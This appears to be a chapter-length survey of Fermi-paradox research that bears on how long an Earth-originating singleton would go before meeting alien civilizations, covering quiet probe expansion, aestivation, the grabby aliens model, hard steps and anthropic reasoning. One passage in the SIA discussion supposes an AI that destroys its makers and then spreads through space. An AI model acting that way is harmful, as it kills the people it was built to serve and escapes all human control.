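### Quiet expansion

All of this assumes that expansion would be visible. In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, Ivliev (2026) argues that AI-run expansion probably would not be. Once machines can build and repair industry away from their home planet, a civilization can send out backups of its knowledge and biology without moving its population or enclosing any stars. Ivliev imagines a 10-kilogram probe traveling at 1% of the speed of light. Its kinetic energy, 4.5 × 10¹³ joules, is about what sunlight delivers to a square kilometer of space near Earth in nine hours. One launch a year for 10,000 years would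 cover every star within 100 light years. If each probe built two or three more on arrival, there could be a million to a billion outposts within a few million years.

These outposts would hibernate for long periods, rarely send signals and use only a small part of the local resources, so no search for waste heat would detect them. This would count as a systematic failure of observation in the table above and would lower the 99.6% figure back toward 52%.

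Ivliev argues that sending the probes takes so little energy that it is worthwhile insurance for any civilization that gives some weight to its own survival and faces some risk of disaster at home. For a singleton, though, energy may be the smallest drawback. A ruler who shared Hanson's worries about colonies might reasonably refuse. Ivliev answers that refusal explains why no old civilization has sent anything here only if all of them have refused for billions of years. That weakens refusal as a complete explanation, but it doesn't show that any particular singleton would expand.

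Even if alien civilizations spread by quiet probes, those probes should have reached the solar system too, and Ivliev concludes that old civilizations of this kind probably never arose close enough to reach us. But few people have looked for small, inactive machines on the Moon or among the asteroids, so finding none so far is much weaker evidence than the survey of 100,000 galaxies.

### Dormant civilizations

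Another proposal is that aliens exist but are waiting. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017), which Sandberg co-wrote, calls this the aestivation hypothesis, after animals that sleep through the summer. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at temperature T releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant, so a joule can erase more bits when the surroundings are colder. Computers have to erase bits to correct errors. The radiation that fills space is now about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero and will cool to about 10⁻³⁰ degrees over roughly a trillion years. A civilization that saved its energy until then could do about 10³⁰ times as much computing with it.

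In *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) reject the physics behind this hypothesis. The energy needed to erase a bit depends on the temperature of space only if the waste heat has to go there. Today's universe is full of objects at different temperatures. A heat engine running between a hot object and a cold one can power the erasure, while the cold object absorbs the disorder. The number of bits this can erase depends on how far the two objects are from equilibrium with each other, and waiting for space to cool does not increase it.

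Waiting would become worthwhile only once a civilization controlled all the matter it could reach and had brought it all to the same temperature. Until then, uncontrolled stars would keep radiating usable energy into space. A civilization saving for the far future would want to stop that waste, but the stars we see are still shining. Bennett and colleagues add that as space cools, even lukewarm gas can run an engine against something colder, which gives a civilization another reason to seize matter early. They admit that their model treats the radiation in space as unlimited, and that a finite supply might undermine both sides' arguments.

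Even if the hypothesis were right, it would be a problem for an expanding singleton. In the 2017 version, a civilization spreads out to secure its raw materials before it goes dormant, so a singleton's probes could reach a galaxy that looked untouched and find that another civilization had already claimed it.

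## When would expanding civilizations run into each other?

Estimating when a singleton would meet another civilization, including any that have not arisen yet, requires a model of how often expanding civilizations appear and how fast they spread. The billion-year figure that Robin Hanson cited against lock-in comes from such a model, often called grabby aliens. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, fitted it to the history of life on Earth, the date when humans appeared, and the absence of alien territory in the sky. They had only one example of a civilization, so their results are rough even if their assumptions are right.

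### Hard steps

The physicist Brandon Carter proposed the central idea in 1983. Before a planet can produce a civilization, it must go through a series of evolutionary transitions in order, such as the origin of life and the first complex cells. Carter suggested that a few of these are hard steps, meaning that the expected wait for each is much longer than the planet stays habitable. Most planets never complete even one. A civilization appears only on the rare planet where every hard step happens to come early.

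Suppose a step has an expected wait of a years. Over a much shorter time T, the chance that it happens is about T/a. If there are two hard steps, both have to happen within T and in the right order, and the chance of that is about T²/(2a₁a₂). For n hard steps it is

P ≈ Tⁿ / (n! × a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ)

The waits for the hard steps do not depend on how long the planet stays habitable (T), so the chance of completing all n steps grows as Tⁿ. Doubling T doubles the chance if there is one hard step and multiplies it by 2⁶, or 64, if there are six. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long is a million times more likely to produce a civilization. Cancer researchers have used the same mathematics since 1953, because a human cell typically needs six or seven rare mutations before it becomes cancerous.

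The same reasoning predicts when the steps happen on the planets that succeed. If n very unlikely events all happened within T, their dates are like n points scattered at random along a line, which divide it into n + 1 gaps of equal average length. This is true even if some steps are much harder than others. On successful planets, a step with an expected wait of a trillion years takes no longer on average than one with an expected wait of a hundred billion, because planets where either step took too long ran out of time.

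### How many steps did Earth take?

Hanson and colleagues use this even spacing to estimate n from Earth's history. They take Earth's habitable period to be about 5.4 billion years, so each gap should last about 5.4/(n + 1) billion years. They compare this with two gaps that geologists can date.

Earth will probably stay habitable for complex life for another 1.1 billion years. Setting 5.4/(n + 1) equal to 1.1 gives n = 3.9 steps. Life appeared about 0.4 billion years after Earth became habitable, and setting the same expression equal to 0.4 gives n = 12.5. The 0.4 figure is uncertain, and estimates from 0.2 to 0.8 billion years give between 26 and 5.7 steps. Hanson and colleagues use 6 as a cautious middle value and consider 3 to 12 plausible.

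This is weak evidence for any particular number. Each gap is a single random draw, and the two draws differ by a factor of three. We also learn little about n from the early start of life if life begins easily, because the first gap would then contain no hard step.

Hanson and colleagues need a rule for whole galaxies as well as single planets. If many planets each follow Tⁿ and all started at the same time, their total also follows a power law. Stars form at different times, so the real total doesn't follow one exactly, but the researchers found that a power law was usually a tolerable approximation. The power is usually somewhat higher for a galaxy than for a planet.

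### Why humans seem early

The smallest stars will shine for trillions of years, far longer than the universe has existed. About 95% of stars outlast the Sun, some by a factor of two thousand. If planets around these stars stay habitable, life there has far more time to complete the hard steps. The chance of completing them grows as a power of the time available, so the extra time makes success much more likely, and most civilizations should then appear long after ours.

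Hanson and colleagues calculated that, under their standard assumptions about stars, fewer than 1% of civilizations should appear as early as ours did if planets can stay habitable for more than a trillion years. With six steps, the figure is still under 11% even if no planet stays habitable for more than 10 billion years.

Expanding civilizations would explain why we appeared so early in the universe's history. New civilizations cannot arise in space that an expanding one holds, so a civilization that finds itself in unclaimed space must have appeared before the universe filled up. The planets of small stars may last for trillions of years, but other civilizations will hold them by then. Compared with other civilizations that appear before the universe fills up, we are not especially early.

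A deadline applies to every kind of life on every kind of planet. Most rival explanations hold that planets of small stars cannot produce intelligent life, for example because of stellar flares or because one side of the planet always faces the star. Hanson and colleagues reply that these problems mostly rule out life that follows Earth's path, and that ocean worlds, which are common, would avoid many of them.

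### The three parameters

In the model, the chance that a region of space has produced an expanding civilization by time t grows as (t/k)ⁿ, where k is a timescale. Each civilization spreads in all directions at the same speed s until it meets another. The three numbers to find are n, k and s.

- **The power n** comes from Earth's history, as above.
- **The timescale k** sets how common expanding civilizations are. Hanson and colleagues assume that humanity has some chance of starting one within about ten million years, so they treat today's date as a random draw from the dates at which such civilizations begin. If k were much smaller, the universe would probably have filled up before now. If it were much larger, we would be an extreme case.
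- **The speed s** comes from the empty sky, because slow civilizations would be easy to see.

Today's date is evidence about k even if our descendants never leave Earth. Hanson and colleagues compare this to guessing the strength of gravity on a strange planet from how high you could jump, without jumping.

They used computer simulations to see what follows. Each run scattered up to 100 million possible starting points at random through space and time, with more at later dates as the power law requires, and then removed every point that an earlier civilization would already have overrun. The remaining points are where the expanding civilizations begin.

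### How the sky can look empty

On average, when an expanding civilization starts, others already hold a third to a half of the universe. This seems to contradict what astronomers see. The explanation depends on how soon a civilization arrives after its first light does.

In the earlier example, a civilization starts a billion light years away and spreads at 80% of light speed. Its frontier reaches Earth after 1.25 billion years, 250 million years after the first light from the civilization. No independent civilization could arise on Earth after that, so observers like us could see the expanding one only during those 250 million years.

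The same reasoning works for civilizations at any distance. Of all those that started τ years ago, the ones whose light has reached us lie within a distance cτ, where c is the speed of light. The ones that would already be here lie within sτ. Since volume grows as the cube of distance, the share that we could see but that would not yet have arrived is

1 − (s/c)³

At half the speed of light this is 87.5%, so an empty sky would be surprising if expanding civilizations were common. It falls to 49% at 80% of the speed of light and 3% at 99%. Hanson and colleagues conclude that expanding civilizations, if they exist, probably spread at more than half the speed of light, and that speeds below a third fit the evidence very badly. The physicist S. Jay Olson reached a similar result with a separate model. *Expanding cosmological civilizations on the back of an envelope* (Olson 2018) found that we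 might see no civilizations beyond the Milky Way even if a substantial fraction of the universe is already full.

We are also unlikely to have missed an expanding civilization because it looked small. Overcoming Bias' *Why We Can't See Grabby Aliens* explains that one near enough to see would almost always look huge. In its example, the civilization's territory would appear as wide as the full Moon a little over three million years after its first light reached us, so it would look smaller than the Moon for only about 1% of the 250 million years in which it was visible.

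Two civilizations expanding toward each other would meet much sooner than one would reach the other's home planet. If a singleton left Earth at the same moment its neighbor set out from a billion light years away, both at 80% of light speed, they would meet halfway after 625 million years. The singleton's leading probes would first see the neighbor expanding about 69 million years before the meeting. Earth would see the expansion only after a billion years, and would learn of the meeting 125 million years after that. If the singleton stayed home, the neighbor would take twice as long, 1.25 billion years, to reach it.

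Suppose the neighbor started 500 million years before the singleton. When the singleton launched, the neighbor would already hold everything within 400 million light years of its home, but no sign of it would be visible from Earth. The two frontiers would meet 375 million years later, only 300 million light years from Earth.

### The forecast

Hanson and colleagues estimate that expanding civilizations now control 40 to 50% of the universe, and that our descendants could meet one in about 200 million to 2 billion years.

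| | n = 6, half of light speed | n = 12, three-quarters of light speed |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest 1% of waits until contact | under 19 million years | under 6 million years |
| Middle half of waits until contact | 490 million to 2.2 billion years | 190 to 880 million years |
| Share of the universe still unclaimed when a civilization starts (middle half of cases) | 32% to 83% | 29% to 81% |

The headline range therefore runs from the lower quartile of the faster scenario to the upper quartile of the slower one, and some waits fall outside it. In the scenario with n = 6, a quarter of civilizations wait more than 2.2 billion years.

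The waits differ between the two columns because a higher n bunches the starting dates together, so neighbors meet sooner. The speed of expansion hardly matters. If every civilization spread half as fast, each would fill an eighth of the volume in the same time. It would take eight times as many civilizations to fill the universe by the same deadline, and they would be half as far apart, so they would take just as long to meet.

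By the time expanding civilizations have filled all the space, each holds between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. At the galaxy density Hanson and colleagues use, that many galaxies fill a ball with a radius of about 230 million to 1.5 billion light years. A singleton's territory would include the whole Local Group, but only between one in 200,000 and one in 700 of the roughly 20 billion galaxies in what Ord calls the affectable universe.

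If the forecast is right, a singleton that lasted ten million years would very probably never meet another civilization, but one that lasted trillions of years would probably make contact in the first few billion. It would then share borders with its neighbors for more than a hundred billion years, until the expansion of space cut the Local Group off.

Hanson and colleagues also consider quiet civilizations, which might be closer. Assuming n = 6, we should expect even one other civilization ever to have existed in our galaxy only if quiet civilizations outnumber expanding ones by more than 10,000 to one. For us to expect one there now, the ratio would have to be above ten million to one, even if each quiet civilization lasts a million years. People who think humanity has a good chance of spreading through space should therefore expect no other civilizations in the Milky Way.

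### What the forecast takes for granted

Hanson and colleagues assume that an expanding civilization holds its territory until another one displaces it. Their model is useless as evidence for lock-in because they assume from the start that such civilizations last. If expanding civilizations often collapsed, they would leave gaps, and a singleton might go longer before meeting another civilization.

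They also assume that frontiers stop where they meet, but only to calculate how many galaxies each civilization ends up with, so this assumption doesn't affect the time until contact. They say that civilizations that meet might fight or keep peaceful borders, and whether such borders would hold depends on weapons and distances that the model leaves out.

Other simplifications matter less. Galaxies actually cluster, and civilizations might travel at different speeds. Most of the simulations use a simplified history of cosmic expansion, and a history closer to the recent expansion acts like a higher n, which would shorten the wait. The approximation for galaxies is worst if humanity is among the first expanding civilizations, and in that case the long waits and large territories are the least trustworthy results. Treating humanity as a random draw from expanding civilizations is a bigger assumption,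 and people who draw different inferences from our own existence get quite different forecasts.

### Were there any hard steps?

The most direct challenge comes from geobiology, the study of how life and Earth's surface have changed each other. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) goes back to Carter's original argument. Humans appeared about 4.6 billion years into a habitable period of roughly 5.6 billion years. If intelligent life usually evolved much faster than this, Carter reasoned, we should find ourselves on a younger Earth. If it usually took about as long as planets stay habitable, that would be an odd coincidence. Carter concluded that it usually takes far longer than planets stay habitable, and that we are a lucky exception. He rejected the fast option only because he could not think of anything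 that would have delayed evolution.

Mills and colleagues say that conditions on Earth delayed the appearance of humans. The atmosphere had almost no oxygen for about the first half of the planet's history. Humans need at least 53 to 59% of today's oxygen level, judging by the highest permanent settlements, and open fires need about 88%. Oxygen probably settled near its present level only around 400 million years ago, so humans could have lived here for only the last 9% of Earth's history. If oxygen had to build up first, we can infer little from our late arrival about how unlikely we were.

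They also question the evidence that particular steps were improbable. The usual candidates are the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals and humans. Each seems to have happened only once, which suggests it was unlikely, but earlier instances may have died out without leaving a trace. The ancestors of plants and algae took in photosynthetic bacteria more than a billion years ago, and biologists long thought this had happened only once. Then they found that the ancestors of an amoeba, *Paulinella chromatophora*, had done much the same about 100 million years ago. Biologists know of only three photosynthetic species of this kind, and if these had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would have recognized them.

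A successful step can also prevent repeats. For example, once photosynthesis had filled the air with oxygen, the oxygen-free conditions in which life first appeared were gone. Mills and colleagues accept that the five candidates are fairly evenly spaced, as Carter's model predicts, and do not claim to have disproved the model.

Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, accepts the delays and keeps the steps. Photosynthesis that releases oxygen appeared roughly half a billion years before oxygen built up, and more than a billion years passed between the first complex cells and the changes that made room for large animals. Watson adds these delays to the formula for the expected date of the last step:

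t = (n × h + Δ) / (n + 1)

Here h is the habitable period and Δ the total delay. Humans appeared about 80% of the way through a habitable period of 5.7 billion years, which gives n = 4 with no delay and about 2.7 with a delay of 1.5 billion years. One of those steps is the emergence of humans. Watson sees no fundamental reason why a technological species could not have appeared at any time in the last 500 million years, which counters the claim that the late rise of oxygen explains our timing.

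Some researchers continue to propose new candidates. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) concentrates on the genetic code and symbolic language.

If Watson is right, there were only two or three steps, which is at or below the low end of what Hanson and colleagues consider plausible. Their forecast would still hold in broad terms, but civilizations would wait longer to meet and control larger territories. Our early arrival would also be less surprising. With two steps, we would still be among roughly the first tenth of civilizations if planets can last 20 billion years, but if the limit is shorter, our timing might need little explanation.

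If Mills and colleagues are right that there were no hard steps, the main reason for the model's power law disappears. But the empty sky becomes harder to explain, because they would expect civilizations to be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough. For the sky to look empty, almost none of these civilizations could go on to expand visibly.

Telescopes may settle part of this disagreement. Mills and colleagues predict that many Earth-like planets that are old enough will have oxygen-rich air. Watson predicts that astronomers will almost certainly find none, though planets with only microbes and no oxygen might be common. Some chemical processes produce oxygen without life, so Watson recommends looking for methane alongside it.

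### Small stars and fast frontiers

The astronomer David Kipping has raised broader objections. According to Hanson's Overcoming Bias post *Kipping on Grabby Aliens*, Kipping thinks that nobody knows whether hard steps exist, that small stars may not produce observers, and that near-light speeds make the theory impossible to test.

About three-quarters of all stars are red dwarfs, which are small and extremely long-lived, yet we orbit a larger star and live in the first 0.1% of the era in which stars shine. In *Solar Hegemony*, Kipping (2025) found that luck explains these two facts about 1,600 times worse than a model in which low-mass stars do not produce observers. Shortening the time that planets stay habitable was not enough by itself to explain them. The best fit rules out observers around stars below about 0.45 times the Sun's mass, and possibly around heavier ones too.

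This is good evidence against luck, but Kipping did not compare the small-star explanation with a deadline explanation. The small-star explanation also doesn't remove the puzzle for anyone who accepts several hard steps. By Kipping's formula, a star of 0.45 solar masses shines for about 125 billion years, more than ten times as long as the Sun. Unless something else makes its planets uninhabitable much sooner, six hard steps would still put most civilizations far in the future.

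On testing, Hanson replies that if we ever saw aliens, we could confirm a fast expansion speed as easily as a slow one, and that engineers will learn much sooner how fast we can travel. The astronomer Avi Loeb objects that near-light travel needs unrealistic amounts of energy and shielding. Hanson answers that he infers the high speed from the empty sky. But if Loeb is right about the engineering, that inference fails, and the empty sky would suggest that expanding civilizations are rare or hard to see.

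### A model without hard steps

Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, drops the hard steps altogether. In this simpler model, every galaxy has the same constant chance per year of launching self-copying probes, starting from a chosen date. The probes spread at speed u, and the share of galaxies they have filled by now is

f = 1 − e⁻ˣ

where x is the expected number of launches that would have affected a given galaxy, whether from inside it or from elsewhere. For all but very slow probes, x grows in proportion to the launch rate and to u³. If launches could begin 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang and probes travel at a tenth of light speed, one launch per million galaxies is enough to fill half the universe by today. Near light speed, probes are ten times as fast, so one launch per billion galaxies is enough.

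Kipping argues that only a narrow range of launch rates would leave the universe about half full. It is half full when x is about 0.69. Ten times as many launches would fill 99.9% of it, and a tenth as many would fill only about 7%. *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (Centauri Dreams, 2026) quotes Kipping's reply to the idea that we simply live in the empty half, which is that small changes to the numbers would quickly fill the rest. On this view, the launch rate has to be extraordinarily low, around 10⁻²⁰ per star per billion years, and most of the universe could well be empty, so a singleton might never meet another civilization.

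Hanson and colleagues would say that a half-full universe needs no fine-tuning. In their model, new expanding civilizations stop appearing as space fills up, so typical ones start while it is partly full. The launch rate only affects when that happens. This argument works if we are typical of expanding civilizations, but much less well if we are typical of some larger group.

*Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) raises the related concern that a universe mostly full of civilizations except around us fits poorly with the cosmological principle, the assumption that our location is not special. The paper also lists testability as an advantage of the idea, since astronomers can search distant galaxies, where any expanding civilizations should be.

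### If expansion is hard to see

The speed estimate assumes that alien territory looks different from empty space. Ivliev describes quiet probes that would leave galaxies looking natural, and accepts that the grabby aliens model limits how many advanced civilizations there can be but doubts that their expansion would be visible. Hanson and colleagues consider a similar case, in which alien territory looks only slightly different and astronomers have not yet noticed. They would then expect its borders to appear as many long, faint circular arcs across the sky.

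In that case the empty sky would not be evidence of how fast civilizations expand, and they might spread slowly. A singleton would still wait about as long for its first contact, but it would end up with far fewer galaxies. If every civilization spread at a tenth of light speed instead of half, each would hold only 1/125 as many.

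## How much does the forecast depend on how we reason from our own existence?

Hanson and colleagues reached their forecast by treating humanity as typical of the civilizations that go on to expand. Other ways of reasoning from the same evidence give very different answers. Using the fact that you exist at a certain time and place as evidence about the universe is called anthropic reasoning, and most people who do it follow either the self-sampling assumption (SSA) or the self-indication assumption (SIA). A singleton that lasted long enough would almost certainly meet other civilizations if SIA is right, but may well never meet one if SSA is right.

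### One civilization or a thousand

Suppose the universe is one of two kinds, which you consider equally likely before taking your own existence into account. The first kind only ever contains one civilization like ours. The second contains a thousand, all the same size and all seeing no sign of the others.

Under SSA, you reason as if you were a random draw from the observers who actually exist. In either universe, every observer lives in a civilization like ours, so your existence doesn't favor either one and the odds stay even. Under SIA, you reason as if you were a random draw from all the observers who might have existed. The crowded universe has a thousand times as many of them, so its probability rises to 1,000/1,001, or 99.9%.

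The results swap if only one of the thousand civilizations resembles ours. Suppose the other 999 arise trillions of years from now, on the planets of small stars. Under SSA, a randomly chosen person in that universe would have only a one in a thousand chance of living in a civilization as early as ours, so the universe with a single civilization now gets a probability of 99.9%. Both universes contain the same number of people in our position, so under SIA the odds stay even.

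The grabby aliens model uses the SSA version of this argument when it treats our early date as a coincidence that needs explaining.

Each rule has an embarrassing consequence. *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2011) describes the one for SIA, using Bostrom's Presumptuous Philosopher thought experiment. Physicists are about to test whether the universe contains a trillion observers or a trillion trillion trillion. A philosopher who follows SIA tells them that the larger number is practically certain, and will bet on it at odds of a trillion trillion to one, even against strong experimental evidence.

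SSA leads to the Doomsday argument, which treats you as a randomly chosen human. About 100 billion people have lived so far, so you are among the first 200 billion. Suppose the total will eventually be either 200 billion or 200 trillion, and you think these equally likely. A randomly chosen human is certain to be among the first 200 billion if the total is 200 billion, but has only a one in a thousand chance if it is 200 trillion. On this reasoning, even before considering any specific danger, you should be 99.9% sure that the human race will end fairly soon.

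SIA cancels the Doomsday argument, because a world with a thousand times as many people also makes your existence a thousand times as likely. But anyone who accepts SIA for this reason also has to accept the presumptuous philosopher's reasoning. *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (Neal, 2006) describes the same dilemma and proposes a third rule to avoid it. SSA also requires you to choose a reference class, the group from which you imagine yourself picked. It could be all humans, everyone in a young civilization or every conscious being, and there is no agreed way to choose.

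### Why SIA implies neighbors

SIA favors more crowded universes only up to a point, because if expanding civilizations were too common, they would have filled the universe by now and left no room for us. Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, calculated where these two effects balance.

Suppose civilizations at our stage appear at a rate γ, a fraction q of them expand, and those that do spread at speed v. The number of civilizations in our position today is then proportional to

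γ × e⁻ˣ, where x = γ × q × v³ × s

The fixed number s depends on the size and history of the universe. As in Kipping's model, e⁻ˣ is the share of the universe that is still empty.

Nobody knows γ to within dozens of orders of magnitude, so Olson and Ord give every order of magnitude the same weight. This weights each value by 1/γ, which cancels the γ in the formula and leaves only e⁻ˣ. The share of the universe still empty today is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, so on average the universe is half full. If we are also sure that no expanding civilization is visible, and such civilizations expand at 80% of light speed, the average share filled falls to about a third.

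Kipping objected that only a narrow range of launch rates would leave the universe about half full. Under SIA, one can reply that most observers like us live in universes within that range, because emptier universes produce fewer of them and fuller ones leave them nowhere to arise. Someone who rejects SIA can't use this reply.

The result fails if expansion is so difficult that almost no civilizations would expand even if every suitable planet had one. The universe could then be crowded with civilizations that never leave home. A singleton from Earth would have many neighbors but would probably never meet them, because whatever kept them at home would probably keep it at home too.

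SIA also changes what we should expect of ourselves. Olson and Ord show that it divides the prior probability of each expansion speed v by v³, and the prior probability of each value of q, the chance of expanding at all, by q. Slower or less likely expansion leaves more room for civilizations like ours.

Olson and Ord imagine someone who thinks it equally likely that the top practical speed is 10% or 90% of the speed of light. Under SIA, the slow option becomes (0.9 ÷ 0.1)³, or 729, times as likely as the fast one, which makes it 99.9% probable. They predict from this that Breakthrough Starshot, a project to send tiny spacecraft to nearby stars at 20% of light speed, should run into unexpected difficulties.

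The fact that we see no alien civilizations pushes the estimate back up, because slow civilizations would be easy to see. The probability of the slow option falls from 99.9% to 88% if we would have noticed a tenth of the expanding civilizations whose light has reached us, falls to 63% if we would have noticed half, and returns to 50% if we would have noticed all of them. Olson and Ord do not estimate how many we would have noticed.

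The empty sky does not change the estimate of q. SIA raises the estimated danger of every obstacle that all civilizations face on the way to expansion, and Olson and Ord conclude that this includes extinction risks. The estimate of q would return to its starting value only if a civilization began expanding. But an AI that destroyed its makers and then spread through space would count as an expansion, so SIA makes that kind of takeover less likely, along with every other expanding singleton from Earth, aligned or not.

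Olson and Ord point out that their two pessimistic predictions depend on the same reasoning. If engineers find that very fast spacecraft are practical, the prediction about speed will look wrong, and we will have less reason to believe the one about survival.

### Choosing what to do instead of what to believe

Armstrong avoids choosing between SSA and SIA by asking what people should do. In anthropic decision theory, you keep the ordinary probabilities but remember that everyone in exactly your position will make the same decision as you.

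Suppose again that the universe contains either one civilization or a thousand, with even odds, and that one person in each civilization can buy a coupon that pays £1 if there are a thousand. A total utilitarian, who wants the greatest sum of wellbeing, counts everyone's winnings. If the coupon costs X pounds, buying it loses X if there is one civilization and gains 1,000 × (1 − X) if there are a thousand, so it is worth buying at any price below about 99.9 pence. An average utilitarian, who wants the highest wellbeing per person, gains only 1 − X if there are a thousand and will pay up to 50 pence.

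The total utilitarian therefore bets like someone who follows SIA, and the average utilitarian bets like someone who follows SSA, though both still think the two universes are equally likely. The philosopher's enormous bet now looks reasonable, at least for an altruist, because a trillion trillion others would win it too. The Doomsday argument becomes a description of how average utilitarians value bets. They value a pound paid out in a populous future less because it raises the average less.

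This is a good way to settle bets, but it does not tell us whether aliens exist. A rule for action could be enough for people designing an AI that might one day meet aliens, because they need to know how much to prepare. But someone living under a bad singleton who wonders whether outsiders will ever end it is asking about a fact, and that fact does not depend on how much they care about other people's winnings.

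### What Cook's model found

*Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* (Tristan Cook, Center on Long-Term Risk, 2022) runs the grabby aliens calculation under all these approaches. The model has eight uncertain inputs. Four describe how hard it is for life to reach our stage, including the number and difficulty of the hard steps. Two describe when planets first became habitable and how long they can stay habitable, and two describe what share of civilizations expand and how fast they expand.

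For the middle version of the model, Cook chose ranges that roughly match the earlier estimate by Sandberg, Drexler and Ord. These ranges give about an even chance, before any anthropic reasoning, that fewer than one civilization ever arises in a volume the size of the observable universe. Cook also assumed that at least 1% of civilizations expand.

Cook then updated on three facts. We appeared 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, our planet has been habitable for about 4.5 billion years and should stay so for about one billion more, and we see no expanding civilizations. The table shows the resulting chance that we are alone in the observable universe.

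| Way of reasoning | Life is easier | Middle version | Life is harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Decision theory, total utilitarian | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| SSA, counting only civilizations that have not expanded | 64% | 85% | 92% |
| SSA, counting all observers | 68% | 89% | 95% |
| Decision theory, average utilitarian | 70% | 89% | 94% |

The figures for decision theory show how much weight someone with those values should give to being alone when choosing what to do, rather than the probability of being alone.

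Lukas Finnveden found in 2019 that SIA implies expanding civilizations in our future and that total utilitarians should act as if such civilizations exist. Cook's model reproduces both results. Cook adds that if nobody from Earth expands, other civilizations will take most of the space we could have had. SIA therefore supports the Civ-Saturation Hypothesis, the view that other civilizations will claim most resources whatever we do.

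SIA gives the same answer however hard we think it is for life to develop, but the answer under SSA varies because there are two ways to explain our early date. Either expanding civilizations will soon prevent new ones from arising, or planets of long-lived stars cannot produce advanced life, in which case we are not early. The second explanation doesn't require aliens, and Cook's starting assumptions make it easy to accept.

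Cook writes in the summary that anyone certain that planets of long-lived stars can support advanced life should conclude, under SSA, that there are most likely expanding civilizations in our future. The model's support for this depends on the other assumptions. When Cook spread the starting probabilities evenly and assumed that some planets stay habitable for at least 30 billion years, the chance that we are alone was still 59%. It fell to 40% when the model ignored the empty sky and used only the fact that nobody has reached us. Cook has also reported lower figures, about 30% and 10%, for two different minimum lifetimes, and these fit the summary better.

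It would therefore help to know whether small stars can host intelligent life. Kipping's evidence that they cannot is largely that we orbit a larger star. Cook's model already uses our position as evidence, so adding Kipping's conclusion would partly count the same fact twice. Direct observations of red dwarf planets would be better evidence.

Of the two possible universes Cook describes in detail, the first fits the evidence best under both SIA and SSA. In it, about 7,000 expanding civilizations arise in each volume the size of the observable universe, spread at 80% of light speed and already hold 22% of space. About one civilization in forty expands. The median time until one becomes visible from Earth is about 1.5 billion years, and one will certainly be visible within about four billion. A civilization from Earth would end up with about 0.1% of the space it could reach, or some 20 million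 galaxies.

In this universe, if no expanding civilization is visible already, the chance that light from one reaches us in the next century is about one in twenty million. If astronomers have overlooked a civilization whose light is already here, the chance of finding one is much higher.

Cook chose the second universe because it matters to a total utilitarian, who cares both about how many others will make the same choice and about how much space each will control. Universes with fewer expanding civilizations leave more space for each, so they get extra weight. This universe has only about 150 expanding civilizations per volume of that size, and 90% of civilizations expand. The median time until one is visible from Earth is about 20 billion years, and a civilization from Earth would get about 31% of the space it could reach.

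Cook also considered that expanding civilizations might simulate people like us, so that most people with our experiences would be simulated. This hardly changes the chance that we are alone. But under SIA, it removes the reason to expect that few civilizations expand, because a universe where few expand would also contain few simulated people.

### Hanson's reply

Cook thinks Hanson and colleagues compared humanity with two different groups. To estimate the number of hard steps from the time Earth has left, they compared us with civilizations on planets that last about as long as Earth. To argue that we are early, they compared us with all civilizations, including those on planets that last for trillions of years.

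The argument is weaker if we use either group throughout. If we count only planets like Earth, our history suggests between three and eight hard steps, but we are not especially early, because stars like the Sun will mostly stop forming and nearly all their civilizations will appear within the next 50 billion years. If we count all planets, finding ourselves on a short-lived one suggests that there were few hard steps or that long-lived planets are barren.

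In *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument* (2022), Hanson replies that the original paper had already claimed this. One has to assume few hard steps or short-lived planets unless there is a deadline. He adds that Cook's starting assumptions nearly rule out having both many hard steps and long-lived planets. In Cook's three versions, the median number of hard steps is zero, one or three, and the median maximum planet lifetime is about 10 billion years. Hanson puts the true median lifetime of planets at 5 trillion years.

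Cook had also tried a starting assumption with a median of 500 billion years, and the chance that we are alone was still 58% under SSA. Hanson replies that this result is weak evidence about the deadline, because most of the remaining probability is on universes with too few expanding civilizations to create a deadline.

In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, Cook accepts that the deadline makes us less unusual but argues that its effect is weak. Suppose planets first became habitable 5 billion years after the Big Bang and the universe fills up at 20 billion. A long-lived planet could then have 15 billion years to produce a civilization, three times as long as Earth had. With six hard steps, it would be 3⁶, or 729, times as likely as Earth to succeed, so our position would still be unusual. In one of Cook's comparisons, a universe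 with about 5,200 expanding civilizations by that date fits our position 10,000 times worse than one with an expected 0.4.

Cook also conceded that the starting assumption about hard steps was naive, because it ignored what biologists know about particular steps. That supports Hanson's complaint, and the 85% figure depends heavily on assumptions that Cook no longer fully defends. But Hanson has shown only that a deadline could explain our date, not that it is the best explanation. Under SSA, given the evidence, the chance that we are alone could be anywhere from about 10% to about 90%, depending mostly on how long planets can support life.

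### Should we count the aliens?

The philosopher Walter Barta argues in *The Grabby Alien Observer Paradox* (2023) that SSA defeats the grabby aliens model. An expanding civilization that filled millions of galaxies would presumably contain vastly more observers than any young civilization, so if you are a random pick from all observers, you should expect to live in an expanding one. In Barta's view, the model explains why we are not late observers around a red dwarf, but it is just as surprising that we are early compared with the aliens.

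One reply is to leave the aliens out of the reference class, because Hanson and colleagues ask when a civilization arises on its home planet, and a colony does not arise in that sense. Barta objects that this choice is arbitrary, because if we may exclude the aliens on the grounds that we know we are not among them, we may also exclude observers around red dwarfs, and then our early appearance needs no explanation.

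Barta also considers ways that aliens could exist with fewer observers among them. Machines might expand in their place, leaving space almost empty of minds. Civilizations might destroy everything around them, for example by triggering a physical process that spreads at nearly the speed of light. Or the aliens might be intelligent but not conscious. Barta finds all of these unappealing, but the last is less exotic for a civilization run by AI than for a biological species. Unconscious machines could still fill galaxies and prevent new life without counting as observers.

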